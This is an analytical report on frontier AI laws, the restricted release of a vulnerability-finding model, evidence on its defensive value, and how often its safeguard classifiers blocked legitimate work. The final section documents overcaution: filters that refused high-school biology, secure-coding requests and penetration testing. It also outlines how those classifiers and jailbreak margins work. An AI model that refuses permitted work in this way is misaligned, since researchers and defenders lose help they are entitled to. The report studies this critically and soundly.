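# Does regulating frontier AI protect or hinder beneficial research and cyber defence?

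## Which rules are in dispute, and how could they help or hinder research?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and government orders that apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of it is new. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. Legislators wrote these laws with catastrophes in mind, above all biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Much of the argument, though, concerns people and institutions that intend no such harm: security staff who want to fix software before attackers break into it, biologists, and the hospitals, banks and public agencies that are deciding how far to rely on AI.

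Supporters of regulation point out that a model able to find flaws in widely used software will find them for anyone who asks. Somebody has to decide who may ask and after what checks, and if developers decide alone, the least careful of them sets the risk for everyone. Supporters argue that clear limits keep the most dangerous capabilities from attackers, give a hospital some assurance about the system it is buying, and make it less likely that a disaster will lead to a panicked ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the study on which California based its law, argued that openness about these models "can advance accountability, competition, and public trust".

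Opponents answer that the rules delay defenders and scientists, who follow them, while attackers can get around them. An attacker can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run, or look for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Opponents argue that security flaws stay open while a hospital's security team waits for the best model, and that delaying a drug also harms patients, though nobody can identify them. They also object to the paperwork. When New York's legislature passed its bill, IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported the view of an industry group, the AI Alliance Association, that compliance would distract companies from the risk work they already do. The group expected developers to keep advanced models out of New York.

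Both arguments treat regulation as one thing, but a duty to publish a document has very little in common with an order to withdraw a model. Most of the rules now in force are much closer to the duty to publish.

### What the laws count as a frontier model

Legislators have used computing power to define which models the rules cover, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. The three American state laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and it can also designate smaller models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules.

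The computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Bommasani and colleagues counted DeepSeek's R1, a cheaply trained Chinese open-weight model, among the frontier models of March 2025, but it is not one of the three models that CSIS, using public estimates from May 2026, placed above 10^26 operations. That count is almost certainly too low, because the estimates put no Anthropic or Google model above the threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the same problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, warning that a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one.

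Cybersecurity and biology dominate the debate because both are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model might read the code of a popular file-transfer program and find a vulnerability that lets a stranger log in without a password. The program's maintainers need that finding to write a patch, but a criminal could use it to break into any company that has not yet installed the patch. In biology, a model might predict which mutations would let an influenza virus escape existing antibodies. Vaccine designers could use that list to make the next vaccine cover those mutations, but someone could also use it to build a weapon. It is often unclear from the question alone which kind of user is asking, so some of the most disputed restrictions depend on who the user is.

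### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure rules make a developer publish how it manages risk and report serious incidents. Testing rules make a developer evaluate a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it to the public. Access rules set conditions on who may use a model. Stop orders bar a developer from releasing a model or make it withdraw one already released.

American state law on frontier AI consists almost entirely of disclosure requirements. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish a report with each new model summarising its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential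 summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its controllers, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. As worded, the cyberattack clause does not cover a human hacker who steers a model through a break-in step by step, even though that kind of misuse is at the centre of the dispute over cyber-capable models.

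New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the differences in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They are mostly in deadlines, penalties and, in Illinois, an outside audit.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | Main duty at release | Power to stop a release on safety grounds |
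|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Publish a summary of risk assessments | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and annual audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California | None |
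| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but nobody examines the model before accepting the statement. As set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

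Fewer rules cover testing. The state laws prescribe no test or passing mark; developers set their own thresholds and report how their models measured up. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a company followed the law's framework and disclosure requirements, but they do not have to test the model. By contrast, *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls for this work "in particular" before a model first goes on the market and lets providers use internal or outside testers.

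None of the four laws contains the kind of access rule critics have in mind. California requires a developer's release report to list any general restrictions on a model's use, but the developer chooses those restrictions. The clearest government access rule of 2026 was a US federal export control, a rule requiring a licence to supply technology to foreigners. In June, it cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

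Of the four, only the EU provides for stop orders. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can call on a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes this as the last step, after requests for documents and then an evaluation of the model. The Commission has indicated that it would rather not go that far, calling technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

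American legislators considered stronger measures. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The legislature repealed that ban before it took effect. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the later state bills that CSIS compared included that requirement. The proposals that became law mirrored what leading companies already did.

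### Who imposed the restriction?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force, and it has no rule about who may use a model. The EU's duties applied in Europe, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Security researchers who could not get Mythos that month were kept from using it by Anthropic's decision.

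The same is true of most refusals that users meet day to day. Users reach closed models only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, so developers can monitor and block what people do with them. They use safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. These produce false positives, legitimate requests that are blocked by mistake or out of caution. Some developers offer verified access, which gives users whose identity and purpose they have checked fewer safeguards or a stronger model. No state law prescribes any of this, so repealing SB 53 would not unblock biologists' questions unless developers chose to change their filters.

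All three state laws require a large developer to follow the framework it has written for itself. If a company promises there to hold back any model with certain hacking abilities until its safeguards pass a test, the promise becomes a legal duty, and breaking it can bring a fine. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company that wrote the promise and the state that made it legally binding share responsibility for any resulting delay.

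Some commitments fall between law and company policy because they are formally voluntary but made under government pressure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider voluntary scheme after a senior White House official had talked publicly about requiring proof of safety. Europe applies pressure more openly. No authority can fine a company merely for declining to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while companies that stay out, most prominently Meta, can expect more demands for information.

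### How a rule reaches the laboratory

The duties described so far fall on developers. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research on AI, and all three state laws let a developer share a model with outsiders for evaluation without triggering the release report. A cancer laboratory that uses a frontier model doesn't have to file anything under these laws. Regulation could hinder its work only through the developer, if the developer releases the model late, charges more for it, blocks certain topics, or doesn't offer it in the laboratory's country.

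Delay and lost access do the most direct damage, and they come mainly from testing rules, access rules and stop orders. Disclosure rules mostly add cost. Illinois will require an annual audit, and both Illinois and New York charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Companies with revenue above $500 million can probably afford these sums, but reporting to several agencies is a nuisance that grows with each state that adds its own rules. All three states let developers meet incident-reporting requirements by complying with an equivalent federal rule, which would help if Congress passed one.

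Uncertainty about what a rule will require, or about whether and how regulators will enforce it, can do harm even when the rule itself is mild. The EU has already postponed its separate rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. A hospital supplier that prepared for the original date of August 2026 may reasonably doubt that the new dates will hold.

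A rule can also protect research. If it keeps a capability from attackers, defenders have fewer break-ins to clean up. If it makes clear what a developer must do, lawyers can approve a project instead of stalling it. A rule may also help by increasing public trust, though this is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited. They argue that careful policy could ease the worry, but the survey does not show that it would.

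Supporters also argue that an orderly system makes a sudden ban less likely. That seems plausible for a system with agreed tests and a known procedure. It is less plausible for disclosure alone, because SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when Washington issued its export directive.

Each of these effects is the difference between what happens under a rule and what would have happened without it. If a developer would test a new model for four weeks anyway, a law requiring six weeks of testing delays the release by two weeks. A law requiring three weeks causes no delay, but it also makes this developer no safer; any safety gain comes from a rival that would have skipped the tests. SB 53 is close to the second case. California's legislature wrote in the act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily and that the problem was uneven reporting. For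 a company already doing this work, both the burden opponents fear and the protection supporters promise should be small.

The same test applies to misuse. Blocking an attacker's request prevents harm only if the attacker cannot get equally good help elsewhere. The state laws partly reflect this by excluding from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly available in much the same form. But the exception applies only if the public source is not a foundation model, the statutes' term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. An answer therefore still counts against the model that gives it even if anyone could get the same answer from a freely downloadable rival.

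## How much do defenders gain from frontier models?

Defenders who are denied a frontier model lose only the help it would have given them. Rough estimates of that help are now possible in cybersecurity, because in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations and kept it from everyone else. The estimates suggest that the model is useful for finding flaws but much less useful for fixing them.

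### From a flaw to a patch

A software company's own security team may find a vulnerability in its product, or an outside researcher may find and report it, often for a fee called a bug bounty. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days while the company writes a patch. If the patch comes early, the finder usually waits about 45 more days before publishing, to give users time to install it. An authorised body, often the company itself, reserves a CVE identifier (a serial number in an international public list) for the flaw and publishes the entry when the flaw becomes public. Many users are slow to install the patch.

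Attackers search the same code. If they find a flaw first, they can exploit it before a patch exists. The flaw counts as a zero-day if they are already exploiting it when it becomes public. Many companies use the term more loosely, for any flaw the developer doesn't yet know about, so the Schneier on Security headline *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) could refer to flaws that nobody was known to be attacking.

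If defenders find a flaw before attackers do, they can fix it before anyone exploits it. But attackers can study the published patch to locate the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch is exposed. Finding a flaw therefore helps most when an attacker would soon have found it too, and when users patch quickly.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. They could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and said it had no plans to release the model generally. This is differential access,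 the policy of giving defenders stronger AI than potential attackers have, or giving it to them earlier.

According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Chinese and Russian companies never had access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who find a large share of the world's published flaws, could use only public models. IBM joined Project Glasswing in May, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October the company moved Glasswing members into a broader verified-access programme.

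The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos Preview through hacking exercises and a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version tested a month later finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them,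 so AISI could not tell how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, produced a similar ranking. Mosk cites its scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards a working attack on a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the two strongest Chinese models at the time, scored 21.4.

These tests mostly measure attacking, though, while defenders mainly need to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, treats the two skills separately. It estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend on about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-writing, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It found no good benchmark for discovering flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after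 April, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Exploit-writing still helps defenders in one way, because they waste less time on nonexistent flaws when a model can demonstrate an attack.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits 271 of these to the new model, all fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had led to 22 fixes.

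The twelvefold rise from 22 bugs to 271 can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, because Mozilla built its own harness between the two scans. This software lets a model write and run tests to confirm a suspected bug, and Mozilla set it working on many files in parallel. Its engineers credit both the better model and the better harness, and they say the harness was already finding an impressive number of bugs with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had seen no bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. However, no team of such researchers could have found them as quickly.

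Mythos Preview found far less in curl, a widely used library for transferring data. It reported five vulnerabilities, of which curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI points out that curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world and that several AI scanners had already checked it. If that explains the result, a new model will help most with the large amount of software that nobody has examined closely yet.

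### Thirteen firms with access, compared with firms without it

Two projects can't show what defenders in general gained. Mosk's study comes closer, covering 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, almost the entire public record for the period. Its main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and the six months after the April launch.

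The Glasswing firms' vulnerability disclosures might have risen even without the model, so comparing counts before and after would mislead. Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences, which uses the growth in a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the model. Suppose disclosures rose from 100 to 250 at the firms with access and from 20 to 25 at the comparison firms. Disclosures at the comparison firms rose by a quarter, so the estimate for the firms with access is that theirs would also have risen by a quarter without the model, to 125. The model's estimated effect is the rest of the rise, from 125 to 250, which is a doubling.

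Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month on a base of 29. This estimate averages growth across firms, so CrowdStrike, which publishes almost nothing, counts as much as Microsoft. Disclosures roughly tripled in an alternative estimate that gives more weight to the firms that publish the most. Google's disclosures rose from 70 per month before the launch to 671 per month between June and September.

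The increase included serious flaws. The number of high-impact vulnerabilities, which allow above-median damage to a system, rose by about 150%, and the number of flaws that a stranger could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI tools have long been good at finding because a crash confirms them automatically.

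The firms probably weren't clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than three months didn't change. Credited finds by the firms' own teams also rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. Only those teams could use the model, so one would expect its effect to appear in their finds.

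### How much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners because their software matters, not at random. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between the two groups, but its estimate would be biased if the partners were going to pull ahead anyway. Mosk checked for this by moving the launch date a year earlier, which produced no effect, and by allowing the partners their own long-run growth trend, which left the estimate at about 100%. Dropping the partners one at a time left it between 100% and 140%. The rise also began in March 2026, when the partners already had early access.

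The choice of Chinese firms for comparison is harder to defend. They are smaller, and they publish under strict state disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. They also had their own AI, so the comparison measures Mythos Preview against weaker models rather than against no AI. The Glasswing firms also had other American models that the Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk separated out the period since Opus 4.6 appeared in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and the rise dating from February was about 57%. Some of that earlier rise is due to Mythos Preview, because the partners were using it in March.

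For a European bank or a mid-sized American software company, the more useful comparison is with firms that could buy every public American model and lacked only Mythos Preview. Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms of this kind, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, and finds that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to theirs. This estimate is only weakly significant by the standard test, and it covers just April and May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. Two months is a short time when finders often wait 90 days to publish. The estimates against Chinese firms were also smaller in those two months than later, so timing probably explains some of the gap between this 40% and the 120% estimated against Chinese firms. The true gain over public models could be anywhere in that range.

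Even this comparison group may have included users of the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published about six weeks after the launch announcement, lists Cloudflare, one of the 26, among the partners using it. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but in Mosk's data it published no vulnerabilities in April and May.

Cloudflare's zero barely changes the 40% estimate, but it shows that the public record only loosely reflects what a company finds. Mozilla's entries have the same problem because it groups internally found bugs together. For Firefox 150, it put 316 of them under three identifiers. A count of published vulnerabilities depends on what a company has found, had time to confirm and chosen to publish, so it can't show how many flaws remain.

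### Outside researchers moved on

Independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such focus, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely than the others to stop working. If this is right, some of the benefit reached companies that never had the model, because skilled researchers examined their software instead.

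The evidence here is weaker. Most of these researchers report very few flaws, so a 57% fall means about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical specialist, and part of the decline may have started in 2025. The Glasswing firms also didn't lack outside help, since outside reports to them roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Mosk doesn't say what tools the newcomers used, but they seem likely to have included public AI models.

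### Attackers have not used the extra flaws, so far

Publishing twice as many vulnerabilities could have given attackers twice as many ideas for attacks. To check whether attackers had used them, Mosk matched the vulnerabilities to two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one kept by the US government and one by the security firm VulnCheck.

| Change at the Glasswing firms after the launch | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 |
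|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| High-impact vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 150% | Not reported |
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down about two thirds |
| Share that were zero-days | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited within three months | Not reported | No clear change |

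The falling shares mostly reflect a rise in the number of published vulnerabilities rather than a gain for defenders. The thirteen firms had been publishing about 29 vulnerabilities each per month, or about 380 in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves, but the firms' customers suffer as many attacks as before. This is roughly what happened, since neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days measurably changed.

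So the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, which was one serious worry about releasing so many vulnerability reports, but they haven't visibly hurt attackers either. Zero-days should become rarer if defenders are finding the important flaws before attackers do. Mosk argues that it is too early to see this, because attackers had prepared most of the zero-days used in 2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and treats the fall in the shares as suggestive.

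Researchers publish ready-made attack code to demonstrate flaws. The number of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities with such code available rose by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures. Attackers hadn't made much use of it within three months, but they can still use it against anyone who hasn't patched.

### Finding has outrun fixing

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% for these repairs. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

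These figures count only fixed and published flaws, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. There is good reason to think such a backlog exists. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, while Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms. The two groups differ, and disclosure always lags discovery, but the first figure is roughly 20 times the second.

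The best view of the queue comes from open-source software, which Anthropic has been scanning itself. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the totals for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
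| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, from 6% to 12%. But in May, Anthropic attributed the low share partly to most reports still being inside the 90-day window. By November that window had closed on all 1,596 flaws reported by May, and Anthropic still knew of only 629 patches in total, including those for flaws reported later. Anthropic may be missing some patches, and some reports that went out without review will be false alarms, but neither seems likely to account for most of the shortfall.

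Checking and patching both cause delays. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to fix them. In May Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Even the Linux Foundation, a launch partner, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that open-source maintainers "have never faced more stress", partly because of AI-generated bug reports.

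Some of the reports weren't worth the stress. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's published ledger nearly five months into the project. Where both Claude and a maintainer had rated a flaw, Claude called 92% of them serious and the maintainers 51%. In 18 cases someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also found only 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard claimed 421, so outsiders should treat Anthropic's totals as approximate. (VulnCheck, which published the analysis, sells vulnerability data of its own.)

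Organisations with paid engineers have coped much better. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to scan their own software and patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. For a volunteer project, a few months of an engineer's time may be worth more than access to a better model. Glasswing budgeted far more for running its model (up to $100 million) than for donations ($4 million), though partners can also use the model to write patches.

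A patch also protects only the users who install it, so a hospital running last year's version of a program gets no benefit from a fix released this year. Neither Mosk nor Anthropic can see how many users have installed a patch.

### What restricting the model achieved

Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't. Nobody can run a study comparing restricted release with general release, because under general release attackers would have had the model too. The results support only the claim that the chosen firms found and fixed more flaws than they otherwise would have. Whether the restriction also prevented attacks depends on what criminals would have done with the model. AISI's tests suggest that criminals could have done a lot against poorly defended networks.

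A head start also helps only to the extent that defenders can fix flaws before it ends. Anthropic expected other companies to build comparable models soon, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after the launch. It was weaker than the version the partners had but close to an earlier one. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Large companies with their own security teams could fix much more in the same few weeks.

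Outsiders did get some of the benefit. A Chinese hospital that runs Windows receives Microsoft's patches like any other customer, but its Chinese-made routers don't get the same attention. Attackers already hijack Chinese routers and cameras in large numbers to attack others, so insecure equipment made by excluded firms is also a problem for firms that had access.

As Mosk notes, the restriction worked much like an export control, even though a private company set it. Anthropic has not named the 40-odd additional organisations from April or the 150 or so from June, so a hospital or bank cannot look up whether the makers of its software were among them.

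## How often do safeguards block legitimate work?

Most people never apply for a restricted model, so they encounter the limits on frontier AI when a public model declines a question or a weaker model answers in its place. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to Project Glasswing partners that day, but with safeguard classifiers that Anthropic called "stricter than would be ideal". At launch, these classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions and much ordinary security work.

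### From a request to a refusal

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes the two stages of Fable's cybersecurity filter. First, a "probe" monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and flags any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained on examples of harmful exchanges and imitation jailbreaks, then reads the flagged traffic. The two results together determine whether Fable may answer.

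When safeguards block Fable from answering in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Programs that call Fable through its programming interface get a refusal unless their developer has switched on the same fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Many requests are neither plainly criminal nor plainly harmless, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A lower threshold catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the probably harmless requests that the filter still blocks the "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only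 material that was probably harmless.

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber filter is meant to separate.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
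| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. Their work is legitimate, but Fable 5's filter is intended to block it. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the filter was not intended to stop that kind of use, so penetration testers would still be blocked even if false positives fell to zero.

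### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Few of the people who ask about security are attackers, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate users. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest is right about 95% of the time. It still blocks 49,950 legitimate requests and 990 malicious ones, or about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

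If the developer raises the threshold, the filter might catch 90% of malicious requests and flag only 1% of legitimate ones. It would then block 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That ratio is far better, but 100 malicious requests get through instead of 10. Going back to the strict setting would stop those 90 extra malicious requests but block 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each extra malicious request stopped, compared with 11 at the looser setting.

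Even a ratio of 444 to one could be justified if a single missed request might lead to a pandemic and each blocked user loses only a few minutes, but not if the malicious requests are for help that any search engine would give. The ratio depends heavily on the share of requests that are malicious. If one request in ten were malicious, the strict filter would block 99,000 malicious requests and 45,000 legitimate ones.

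A better filter can improve both numbers at once because it separates the two groups more accurately, but it takes time to build. Developers who want to release a model before the better filter is ready can only move the threshold.

### What testers found at launch

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on total disruption, not the 5% false-positive rate some practitioners took it for. It is also an average over all users, including those who never asked about biology or cybersecurity. Testers who tried particular subjects got very different results.

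| Test of Fable 5 in June 2026 | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|
| All user sessions, from Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Anonymous test: high-school biology | 15 of 15 questions |
| Anonymous test: virology | 11 of 15 questions |
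| Anonymous test: computer security | 0 of 15 questions |
| Anonymous test: mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 questions |

The Artificial Analysis, Agents' Last Exam and Vals AI results come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The rates for each subject are rough because each had only 15 questions, but the filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, so it was evidently reacting to the subject of a question rather than its danger.

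The two cybersecurity results in the table look contradictory. The most likely explanation is that the filter lets textbook knowledge through but reacts to practical work, which would also fit security researchers' complaints. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* describes two of these. Valentina Palmiotti, who runs offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 turned down even a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief had the same trouble with prompts that mentioned CVEs. Anthropic lists secure coding and patching as benign, so these blocks were failures even by its own standard.

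In CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, users of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 said the guardrails hindered defensive tasks but did not seriously prevent them. One of them, Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx, objected that OpenAI's tool would scan local files but not code stored on GitHub, where his customers keep much of theirs.

Almost all the refusals come from the filters rather than the model. In Anthropic's tests without the extra safeguards, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused none.

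When a weaker model answers a blocked request, the user loses the difference in quality between its answer and Fable's, which on some tasks is close to nothing. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the filter blocked. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 56%. So a chemistry student using the app would hardly have noticed a difference in quality, while a company whose software had no fallback would have lost well over a third of its answers.

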